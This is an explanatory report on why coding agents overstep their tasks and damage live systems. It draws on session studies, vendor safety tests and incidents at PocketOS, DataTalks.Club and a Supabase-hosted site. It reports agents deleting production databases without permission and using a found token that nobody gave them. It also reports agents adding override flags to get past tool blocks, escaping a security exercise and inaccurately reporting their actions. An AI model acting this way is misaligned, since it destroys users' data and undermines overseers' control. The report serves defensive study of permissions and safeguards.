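*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of staged temptations by using logs of real work. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find episodes of "misalignment", which they define as a breakdown that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or objected. After a second check, 16,118 episodes remained.

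Self-initiated overreach made up 10.20% of those episodes, or about 1,640. This is a share of visible breakdowns, not of sessions or tasks, since one session can contain several episodes and many contain none. The count omits overreach that the developer never noticed or quietly undid.

In some of these cases, a developer asked a question about the code, and the agent treated it as permission to change the code. In others, the agent took a narrow task as a reason to add infrastructure or redesign something nearby. Developers took over the work more often after overreach than after any other kind of breakdown, probably because undoing a change is easier than describing how to undo it.

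The 10.20% figure also excludes some overreach in the broader sense. Tang and colleagues counted violations of a developer's explicit instructions separately and found them in 38.33% of episodes. Many were minor, such as an agent asking for confirmation after being told to stop. Others were unauthorized destructive commands, including changes to cloud infrastructure that put users' data at risk.

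Serious damage was rare across all types of episode. In 90.50% of episodes, the only harm was wasted effort and lost trust, and in 8.44% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in eleven episodes, or 0.07%. In most of those eleven, the agent crossed an explicit limit, for example by publishing a release without confirmation or by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. The severity labels were the least reliable in the study, matching the researchers' own judgement in 64% of a test sample.

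These figures may not apply to operations work. Public projects whose owners share their agent logs probably include little maintenance of large live systems, and the researchers note that private and internal work is underrepresented. Developers were also present to object, and in cases where the log showed that a problem was solved, the agent corrected itself without prompting only 2.99% of the time. An agent working overnight on a server would have nobody to object before the damage spread.

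### Developers' own tests

AI companies have started to test for this behaviour before they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report from February, states that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made while the agent was working. For instance, a model might discard the unfamiliar changes to return to a state it recognized.

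OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them in place. It also added instructions to the Codex program telling the model to clarify such conflicts with the user. On OpenAI's test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88, according to a copy of the results published by OwnYourAI. The first model in the series, GPT-5-Codex, had scored 0.66. The test covers a narrow situation, so the remaining 12% doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.3-Codex destroys data in normal use.

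*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects user reports of destructive behaviour by a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after the model ran "destructive integration tests" unprompted, and another user reported that a clean-up task wiped nearly every file on his Mac. In every incident Vaughan lists, the model had full access and no sandbox. Such reports can't show how common the problem is, but the database loss is a clear example of unrequested work affecting a live system.

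OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when the task is difficult or impossible. It based the test on a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a security exercise and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to warn that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

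An outside test by the UK's AI Security Institute supports that warning. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulated security exercises more often than Sol did, sometimes after reasoning that an action was out of scope but not explicitly forbidden.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model continued without asking for permission or failed to report accurately what it had done. The press accounts give no failure rates, so it is unclear how much worse it was than GPT-6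 Astra. The decision shows that OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to hold back a product, although its previous model had scored perfectly on one test of the same behaviour.

### Possible causes

The most common explanation is that training rewards agents for finishing tasks. A program can easily check whether code passes its tests, but checking whether the agent respected every limit is harder. If a forbidden shortcut earns the same reward as a permitted route, training doesn't teach the agent to prefer the permitted one.

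Tang and colleagues suggest this explanation because faulty code made up a shrinking share of breakdowns over time, and violations of explicit instructions a growing share. This is weak evidence, because when one share falls, others must rise, even if the behaviour behind them has not become more common. The share of self-initiated overreach also fell over the same period.

GPT-6.1 Astra became better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but worse at staying within its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with respecting scope. The two changes hint that persistence makes a model more likely to overstep, but they don't show that one caused the other, and OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause of the regression. GPT-6 Astra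 seems to be a counterexample, at least on OpenAI's own tests, where it was both more capable than Sol and less likely to overstep.

The strongest evidence that rewards matter comes from GPT-5.3-Codex, which became more careful after OpenAI rewarded it for preserving the user's edits. This shows that a suitable reward can reduce one kind of destructive action, but not that earlier rewards for completing tasks caused that behavior. The published score also doesn't separate the effect of this training from other differences between GPT-5.3-Codex and the model it was compared with.

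Missing limits are another possible cause. The paired runs in Overeager-Gen are a controlled test of this because only the declaration of limits changed, but the effect was strong only in the selected scenarios. The harness is a third possible cause. The evidence for it is fairly good, since the same model behaved very differently in different harnesses, but it is not known which part of the harness is responsible.

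Some overreach may come from misunderstanding. In the real sessions, 39.29% of overreach episodes also involved a misreading of what the developer wanted. An agent that takes "could this table be simpler?" as a request to simplify the table may treat the change as part of its task. A written list of forbidden actions would not correct that misreading, but a rule that questions never authorize changes might. That rule would do little about the agent that disabled the login check, because that agent had interpreted its task correctly.

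## How a found or inherited credential gives an agent too much power

An agent that oversteps its task can do only as much damage as its access allows. Disabling a login check requires permission to edit files, but deleting a production database usually requires a credential that the database's host accepts. The developer may have given the agent such a credential, or the agent may find one on the developer's computer.

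An agent's effective authority (everything it can cause with what it can reach) can therefore grow without anyone deciding that it should. In the shop example, the developer may not have known about the production key the agent found. To know what an agent can do, a company has to list every credential the agent could find and everything each one permits. Such a list is hard to complete because, as Salomon and colleagues point out, agents can discover new credentials while they work, call services that call other services, and hand tasks to other agents.

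Enforced controls reduce an agent's effective authority. If the shop's database server rejected all delete requests sent from developers' computers, the key would still be in the file, but the agent could not use it to delete the database.

### Why a token for a small job may permit everything

A token is a string of characters that a program sends with a request. The server checks that the token is valid and looks up what its holder may do. It doesn't check why somebody created the token. If a service gives every token the same permissions, a token that a developer created to change a web address can also delete a database.

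Services often offer narrower tokens, but these tend to permit a whole type of operation. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, describes how a user can permit an agent to make any transfers under OAuth, a common standard for giving one program access to another, even if the task is only to send $100 to Bob. Likewise, an agent that has to delete one temporary database might receive permission to delete any database in the account.

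Sharma and colleagues propose deriving the permission from the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that dividing a task into permitted operations can be ambiguous. If the request is "clean up the old database", a system that derives a permission from it has to choose between the same two databases that the agent does.

According to the same paper, a company can restrict which tools an agent sees, whether the current step may use a tool, which object the tool may act on, how much data comes back, and how much authority the agent can pass to another agent. Limiting the agent to a short list of tools would not prevent it from deleting the wrong database if deletion is on the list, because the mistake is in which object the tool acts on. The paper adds that developers are tempted to give agents broad credentials at the start because agents are useful for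 their flexibility.

Even a careful developer can't always identify a single smallest permission for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. There was no single smallest permission for 29.8–33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to access Microsoft's services, or for 3.2% of Google tasks. Two different permissions could each be just enough for the task, but each allowed operations that the other did not. Ranking permissions by level often fails to separate them. For example, Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses a program can call to request an operation) and one that reaches 355.

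### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database with Railway, a cloud provider. A coding agent deleted that database on 24 April 2026 (the date comes from Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*). Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X that weekend.

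According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent then looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to a service. He writes that Railway gave no warning that the token could also be used to delete volumes.

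The agent used the token to send a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The request contained the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID, a string of letters and numbers, but nothing that identified the environment as staging or production. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

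Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer clients no longer had an account in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

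Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. By Crane's account, Cooper replied that such a deletion should not be possible. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By the time of the post, PocketOS had restored the old backup and its customers were working again, with large gaps in their records, so the 30 hours are not the length of the outage. Neither company has said how long the service was completely down.

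Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway says the recovery was complete, and it has since changed its API so that customers can undo a deletion within 48 hours.

### What the two companies dispute

Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the API deleted the volume immediately. The two versions differ on the tokens and the backups.

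| Question | Crane, PocketOS | Abdelwahab, Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could the customer have made a narrower token? | No, every token has full power | Yes, for one workspace, project or environment |
| Why was this token so broad? | Railway gave no warning | The right scope existed, but the process didn't make the choice obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | They were in the deleted volume and went with it | They looked unavailable to the customer; Railway also keeps separate disaster backups |

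Only Crane describes the staging task, the credential mismatch, the purpose of the token and the unrelated file. Abdelwahab agrees that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated to the database. He is probably relying on Crane for that, because Railway could see the request that reached its API but presumably not the session in Cursor.

Each side seems to be partly right about the tokens. If Abdelwahab describes the options correctly, Crane was wrong that a customer could not limit a token to one environment. But Abdelwahab mentions no way to let an ordinary token change domains but not delete volumes. The only option he describes with finer permissions is OAuth, which Railway designed for outside apps. If PocketOS used its custom domains for the live service, as seems likely, a token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume, though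 the limit would have protected everything else in the account.

PocketOS couldn't restore its recent data that weekend without Railway's help, whichever account of the backups is right. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion spread to the backup records and made the backups appear to be gone. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

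### Who was at fault

The most direct cause was the agent's decision to delete a volume without checking what it contained. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though this explanation is weak evidence of its actual reasoning. Even if the guess had been correct, the agent would have deleted the volume without permission, using a token it had not received for the task.

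Crane also blames Cursor, which advertised guardrails against destructive commands. He had also written safety rules for the project, and he argues that both protections failed together. The only specific rule in the explanation he published forbids destructive commands in `git`, which manages versions of code, so it did not strictly cover a request to Railway. His post doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. Tom's Hardware found no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

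Railway accepts some responsibility for the token. Abdelwahab writes that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the job required. He is more defensive about the API, because automated programs rely on it to carry out authenticated requests without confirmation. This is a reasonable objection to a confirmation prompt, which would interrupt those programs and which an agent could probably answer itself. But it doesn't explain why a deletion through the API was immediate when the same deletion on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours.

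Other critics blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane's reply: "Didn't give it access, it found it." This may be true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because an agent can use a token in any file it can read, whether or not anyone meant it to have the token. Crane defends himself better when he says that he didn't know how powerful the token was and would never have stored it if he had.

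These explanations are compatible because, as in the shop example, any one of several changes would have prevented the deletion. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach, or Railway could have offered a token that could only manage domains. Either would have worked even if the agent had made the same bad guess.

### OWASP's account of excessive agency

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, has a name for this kind of problem. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong. The definition covers honest mistakes as well as attacks. OWASP identifies three causes:

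- **Excessive functionality:** the agent has tools that can do more than the task needs. For example, a tool for reading documents may also be able to delete them.
- **Excessive permissions:** the tool connects to another system with more rights than it needs. A tool that only reads from a database might log in with an account that can also change and delete records.
- **Excessive autonomy:** the agent can take a high-impact action without an independent check, such as deleting a user's documents without asking the user.

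All three were present at PocketOS. The agent could send any web request, the token permitted deletion, and neither Railway nor, apparently, Cursor paused the request to get approval.

OWASP recommends replacing open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command, with tools that do one specific thing. This works better for an assistant that summarizes emails than for a coding agent, which needs a shell for much of its work. The PocketOS agent made the deletion with `curl`, a common developer tool for sending web requests. Removing `curl` would be inconvenient and probably ineffective, since an agent that can write and run code can send the same request in other ways. Most companies will therefore have more success limiting an agent's permissions and autonomy than its functionality.

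OWASP also advises that the system receiving a request, rather than the model, should decide whether to allow it. It says logging and rate limits can reduce damage but not prevent it. They would have helped even less at PocketOS, because the agent needed only one request to do the damage.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's August 2026 list of the main risks for applications built on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP (2026) says it compared experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents for this edition. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, says expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. The ranking covers every kind of application, including those that attackers manipulated,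 so it can't show how often coding agents cause accidents in production.

### Excessive privilege before anything goes wrong

A company that looks only at incidents will notice excessive privilege too late. Salomon and colleagues want security teams to record it as a weakness in its own right, which they call an agentic posture vulnerability. "Posture" here means the whole set-up, including the agent's tools, credentials, network access and approval settings. Their August 2026 paper gives four conditions, all of which must hold:

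1. The set-up lasts beyond a single event or session.
2. It applies to at least one type of task that the company approves or routinely expects.
3. The agent can reach an effect with serious consequences.
4. That effect goes beyond the agent's mandate, lacks a check that should come first, or would leave too little evidence for the company to trace and control what happened.

The mandate is what the agent is authorized to do for the task. Salomon and colleagues would establish it from the user's instructions, tickets, company policies and approved exceptions. This evidence may support an action, contradict it or leave it unclear whether the action is authorized. In unclear cases, someone should review the action. Letting an agent use a tool doesn't authorize everything the tool can do, such as every deletion a database tool can perform.

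If Crane's account is accurate, PocketOS met all four conditions before 24 April. The token was stored in a file, the agent could reach that file during routine staging work, the token could delete production data, and no check would have blocked the deletion. Nothing would have looked wrong until the agent ran into the credential mismatch.

Salomon and colleagues illustrate their idea with a case in which nothing was lost. Three developers on one team had turned off confirmation of their agents' individual commands because the interruptions slowed their work. Their computers also held credentials for production databases. While helping to debug a program, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table and everything in it, on production systems.

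The developer had created both temporary tables shortly before and planned to rebuild them. A later review found that the deletions matched the work the agents were supposed to do. The company had no reason to treat them as security incidents, and a reviewer could reasonably have closed an alert about either command as harmless.

The set-up was still dangerous because the same agents, with the same credentials, could have deleted a table full of customer records, and no control distinguished such a table from a temporary one. Closing the alert would not have fixed this, nor would blocking only `DROP TABLE`, since there are other ways to destroy data. Salomon and colleagues suggest giving the agents read-only access to production by default, with temporary extra rights when a task needs them, and then testing that the dangerous command no longer works.

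Both agents chose the correct table, which could support a more favourable view of them, but two successes are weak evidence of how often an agent would choose correctly. The case records are also confidential, so outsiders can't check the account by the authors, who work for the security company Bluebear Security. The argument about exposure holds even if the details aren't typical, because an agent that can delete any production table without a check can delete an important one.

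Deciding which exposures to fix is harder. The definition probably covers many ordinary development set-ups, and Salomon and colleagues concede that its boundary depends partly on judgement and that they have no validated way to score severity. They have proposed but not run an experiment to test whether removing an agent's authority prevents more kinds of risky action than a rule against one observed command.

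### Whether agents can choose minimal permissions

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can work out which permissions a task needs and request only those. Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. The test, AuthBench, consists of 120 realistic terminal tasks. A model receives the task and a view of the computer's files, then writes a policy that states which files the agent may read, change or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs checked whether the task still worked and whether an attack succeeded.

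The models often left out a permission that the task needed while also granting access to sensitive or irrelevant files. This is worse than only granting too much access, which a company might correct by telling the model to be stricter. Here, a stricter model could block even more of the necessary files and still expose a password.

Yan and colleagues found that more reasoning made each model more consistent in its own kind of error. Some produced broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others produced tight policies that broke the task. Results improved when the model first simulated the task and listed everything it might need, then reviewed each item. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and attacks succeeded less often on every model tested.

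AuthBench covers permissions for files on one computer, so its results may not carry over to cloud services. Even a model that chose permissions perfectly would need a service that offers the right ones. An agent asked to manage PocketOS's domains could have concluded that it didn't need to delete volumes, but that would have helped only if it could get a token that couldn't delete them.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, which tests how agents choose tools rather than how they write policies. A limited tool is enough for the task, but a more powerful one is also available. Agents commonly chose the more powerful tool, and did so more often after the limited one had failed temporarily. General safety training did not reliably prevent this. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little after a failure, while training aimed specifically at the problem substantially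 reduced the unnecessary use of powerful tools.

Newer models still have this problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, FORTIS, which tests whether a model chooses the least powerful skill sufficient for a task and stays within that skill's limits. Ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed substantial over-privilege across the three areas tested.

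Agents may choose over-privileged tools because they don't know how powerful those tools are. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested this by running all 544 ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models, with and without each tool's privilege level in its description. Including the level lowered the rate of over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. Adding irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect, so longer descriptions alone don't explain the improvement.

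With most models, however, the labels mainly delayed use of the powerful tool until the model had tried the ordinary ones. A clear label on the Railway token might therefore have warned Crane not to store it, but might have done less to restrain the agent, which looked for a token only after its ordinary credentials had caused a problem.

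## How ordinary commands reach production by mistake

Even without a forgotten token, an agent can damage a live system by running a command that developers run safely every day, but in the wrong place. Many commands take their target from an environment variable, a configuration file or the folder they start in, rather than naming it in the command itself.

Prisma, a tool that connects programs to databases and runs migrations, has several commands that act on whichever database the project's `.env` file specifies. One of them, `prisma db push`, changes the database to match the structure described in the code and can delete data that no longer fits. That rarely matters on a developer's test database, but the same command runs on production if the file contains the production address.

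Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, mentions an agent that dropped 87 tables after a request about a single field. The `.env` file pointed at production, and the database tool didn't check. Madden adds that warnings can make matters worse. When a tool blocks a risky command because no person is present, its error message often names the option that overrides the block, such as `--force` or `--accept-data-loss`, and an agent trying to get past the error may add it.

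Madden blames the tools rather than the agents. This conclusion suits the company, because the post promotes a new version of Prisma that lacks the most dangerous commands. But the post also criticizes the company's own earlier product, which makes the description of the problem easier to believe.

### How Terraform keeps track of real systems

Which resources a Terraform command affects depends on a state file, which records what already exists. The code might describe one database, but a cloud account can contain several, and the state file identifies the one the code refers to. In an example from *Purpose of Terraform State*, by HashiCorp, the company that makes Terraform, the code calls a server `foo` and the state file links that name to the server's ID, `i-abcd1234`. The file also stores the resources' settings and the order in which Terraform has to delete them.

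By default, Terraform stores its state in an ordinary file in the folder where the developer runs Terraform. HashiCorp's *State* warns that developers can lose this file and recommends shared remote storage.

Three commands use the state file. `terraform plan` checks the current condition of the resources recorded in the file, compares them with the code and lists the changes that would make the two match. It doesn't carry out those changes. `terraform apply` makes the same comparison and carries them out. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource recorded in the file. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*, both `apply` and `destroy` ask for confirmation, but a user can turn off the prompt.

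Suppose the code describes one server and one database, and both are already running. The effect of each command depends on what the state file lists:

| Resources in the state file | `terraform apply` | `terraform destroy` |
|---|---|---|
| The running server and database | Changes nothing | Deletes both |
| None | Tries to create a second server and database | Deletes nothing |
| Only a second server and database, created by mistake | Changes nothing | Deletes the second pair and leaves the originals |

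`terraform destroy` can delete production, delete unwanted duplicates or do nothing, depending on the state file, which isn't named in the command. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* describes it mainly as a way to clean up temporary environments. A developer can preview the deletions with `terraform plan -destroy`, or limit them to a named resource and whatever depends on it.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

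DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering and related subjects. On the night of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the course platform's live infrastructure, including a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, published a detailed account of the deletion, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

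Grigorev wanted to move a different website, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud. He already managed the course platform with Terraform and decided to add the new site to the same set-up. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but he told it to combine them because sharing a private network would save him perhaps $5–10 a month. Changes to the new site then went through the same Terraform set-up as the live platform.

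He had also recently changed computers. He assumed the state file was in remote storage, but it was on the old machine. At about 10 pm he let the agent run `plan` and then `apply`. Without the state file, Terraform had no record of the running platform and began to build it again. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources, stopped the agent and asked why it was creating so many. The agent correctly explained that Terraform was working as if nothing existed yet. He cancelled the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

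Grigorev then asked the agent to identify the new resources with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. While the agent worked, he copied the Terraform folder, including the state file, from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the new resources with the old ones.

The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. At some point the agent wrote: "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy." It explained that since Terraform had created the resources, removing them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler.

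This plan would have been reasonable before the agent replaced the state file. The current file presumably listed only the duplicates, so `destroy` would have removed only them. With the old file in place, the same command deleted the course platform and probably left any remaining duplicates running.

Grigorev thought the agent's argument was logical and didn't stop it. At about 11 pm the command deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the machines that ran the platform. He found out when he opened the course site and it was down.

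The automatic backups had disappeared with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had more than 1.9 million rows, and all the homework assignments were visible again. Grigorev had upgraded his support plan to get a faster response, and the upgrade added about 10% to his cloud bill. He writes that without the copy, the data from older courses would have been lost permanently.

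### Which warnings could have stopped it

Claude first advised Grigorev to keep the projects separate. Following that advice would probably have prevented the loss, because the agent would have had no reason to handle the course platform's state file. The long list of new resources later alerted Grigorev to a problem, but he set about cleaning up the duplicates instead of stopping work until he had sorted out the state file.

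Terraform's confirmation prompt would have been the most specific warning. According to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, so Terraform did not pause for confirmation. A pause would have given him time to read the list of resources about to be deleted, which included the course database. The agent's message named only the command, which sounded right.

Retellings of the incident tend to simplify the cause. Fortune (2026) traces it to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but Terraform could delete the platform only after the missing state file was restored in the middle of a clean-up. Financial Express' *Prompt like a 6-year-old* quotes another founder, Varunram Ganesh, who mocked Grigorev for telling Claude to destroy the infrastructure and then complaining when it did. But in Grigorev's account, the agent proposed the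 command and he failed to object.

Grigorev accepts the blame and says he relied too much on the agent. He told the interviewer in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches Terraform, so inexperience doesn't explain the mistake. He has since moved the state file to shared storage and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

### The Supabase reset

In the other case, a developer reported in late July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had wiped a live database hosted by Supabase. The command was `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure and lists the differences. To find out what structure a folder of migration scripts would produce, Prisma runs the scripts in a disposable "shadow database". It empties the shadow database first, without a confirmation prompt.

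Prisma can often create a shadow database by itself, but some cloud hosts don't allow this, so the developer has to supply an address. Although the command name `diff` doesn't suggest a risk of data loss, Prisma's documentation warns that using the main database's address for this purpose might delete all its data.

The fullest description is in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report. A developer reworking comparison pages on a personal website connected a coding agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database's address where the shadow database's address belonged.

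Prisma emptied the database and rebuilt it from an outdated folder of migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables and removed user accounts, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were missing entirely after the rebuild because the old migrations didn't include them. A few minutes later, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that the database was gone and accepted blame. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

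AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) says the reset "reportedly" happened, and this caution is appropriate because the accounts go back to the developer's own Reddit post, which says the agent wiped the entire database within ten minutes. Neither the incident entry nor Antipov's report cites a server log or a statement from Anthropic or Supabase. Madden also mentions the case, but cites posts on X rather than any evidence from Prisma. Some retellings are also careless. An article excerpted in the incident entry dates the reset to early August, although Antipov had reported it before then.

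The mechanism, on the other hand, is well documented, and other people have described the same accident. Three Railway customers posted about it on the company's support forum:

- bushmasterhtps (2026), in *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, lost about nine months of work records in May.
- yousefnijim (2026), in *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*, found all 37 tables empty on 17 July.
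- azarapersi, in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, lost every table in the database of a live business.

None of the three posts mentions an agent or rules one out. Railway replied to each that it does not restore data after a user-initiated action. These posts make the Supabase story more plausible but can't confirm it. They also suggest that the command is easy for anyone to misuse.

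### What the two cases share

In both cases the agent apparently acted on a plausible but wrong assumption about what its command would affect. At DataTalks.Club, it treated the state file as a list of duplicates. At Supabase, by Antipov's account, it mistook the live database for a temporary one. The credentials were valid and the tools worked as designed, so neither agent got an error that might have corrected its assumption.

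The agent in the Supabase case may instead have recognized the database as live, since the developer had deliberately connected the agent to it, but treated `migrate diff` as a harmless comparison when the command would empty the database. If so, a clear "production" label on the address would not have helped, though it would help an agent that is confused about which database it is using.

In the DataTalks.Club case, the old state file listed the course platform's resources, and a preview of the deletion would have shown them. Grigorev knew what the file covered, but because he had delegated the work, he didn't see the agent start using it. The agent had handled the file but apparently didn't connect it with the platform that the agent was supposed to protect.

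The state file also let one command control everything the platform needed. Ji and colleagues blame similar shared controls for the high overscope in live operations.

A tool can check some assumptions itself. In Prisma 8, each database records the version of its structure, and Prisma runs a migration only if the database is at the version where that migration starts. Madden says this stops a migration when the `.env` file points at the wrong database. But if staging and production are at the same version, as many teams intend, a migration planned for one would pass the check on the other.

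### The same mistake by human operators

Engineers made this kind of mistake long before coding agents existed. In January 2017, GitLab ran its service on a primary database and kept a secondary copy on standby. The two servers' addresses, `db1.cluster.gitlab.com` and `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`, differed by one character.

GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how heavy load that evening broke the process that copied data from the primary database server to the secondary. To restart it, engineers had to empty the secondary's data folder and copy everything again from the primary. The copying program hung without a useful message. At about 11:30 pm UTC, one engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left files behind and tried to delete the secondary's folder again, but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The engineer noticed and stopped the command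 within a second or two, but it had already removed about 300 GB.

GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours. The company's normal backups had failed, so it restored a copy that an engineer had made for testing about six hours before the deletion. It estimated that the data loss affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

This closely resembles the DataTalks.Club case. A command suitable for one target ran on another after several attempts to get past an obstacle. The engineer's theory about leftover files was wrong. A colleague who was absent at the time later explained that the program was waiting, as it normally does, for the primary to send data. People, too, act on guesses when they lack relevant knowledge.

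Agents' speed seems to explain less of the damage than one might expect. GitLab's engineer reacted almost immediately and still lost the database, because a deletion runs just as fast when a person starts it. Agents mainly shorten the time between commands, when a person might have second thoughts. The shorter gaps could have mattered at Supabase, where the agent reportedly wiped the database within ten minutes of starting. At DataTalks.Club, however, Grigorev saw the agent's plan in time to stop it, but he agreed with the plan.

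A bigger difference is probably that agents lack background knowledge. GitLab's engineer knew what each of the company's two servers was for, so they could recognize the mistake as soon as they noticed which one they were on. An agent may know a system only from the files and command output in its current session. If these don't show that a database is live, the agent has no memory of running the service to fall back on.

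The way an agent explains itself may also make its mistakes harder to catch. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) names tiredness as a factor in GitLab's outage, and the company's own account describes an engineer who wasn't sure what was going on. A colleague might notice that an engineer is tired or unsure and step in. Claude, however, gave Grigorev a short, tidy reason for using `destroy`, with no sign that it had checked the state file, and Grigorev, who teaches the tool, was convinced.

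Agents also let people without this training run the same commands. According to an article excerpted in the AI Incident Database entry, the Supabase developer identified as a "vibe coder", someone who builds software mainly by prompting a model. Such a developer was unlikely to spot the danger in an option called `--shadow-database-url`. These cases do not show whether agents choose the wrong target more often than engineers do.

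GitLab chose to work on recovery rather than concentrate on blocking particular commands. It also planned to change the command prompt on its servers to show engineers more clearly which machine and environment they were using. That change might help an agent less, because a harness typically returns a command's output to the model without the command prompt. To have a similar effect, the command itself would have to print the environment's name before changing anything, and the agent would have to read it before continuing.

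## Why agents break change freezes

A company that can't rely on an agent to recognize production can impose a change freeze, which forbids all changes for a while. A freeze should be easier to follow than an instruction to delete the right database, because the agent doesn't have to identify the right target. Agents have still changed live systems during freezes. The best-known case happened in July 2025 on Replit, an online service for building software with an agent.

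### Enforced and written freezes

At many software companies, new code reaches production through a deployment system, a program that tests the code and installs it on the live servers. To enforce a freeze, an administrator sets a start and end time, and the system rejects every deployment in between. It checks only whether the request falls within the freeze, so it blocks the deployment whether an engineer forgot about the freeze or an agent made a mistake.

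A freeze enforced by the deployment system blocks only changes that go through that system. An agent with a database password can still connect directly and delete a table, so the administrator also has to make that login read-only until the freeze ends. Companies also tend to keep an override for emergency repairs. If the agent's credential includes it, the freeze still depends on the agent's judgement.

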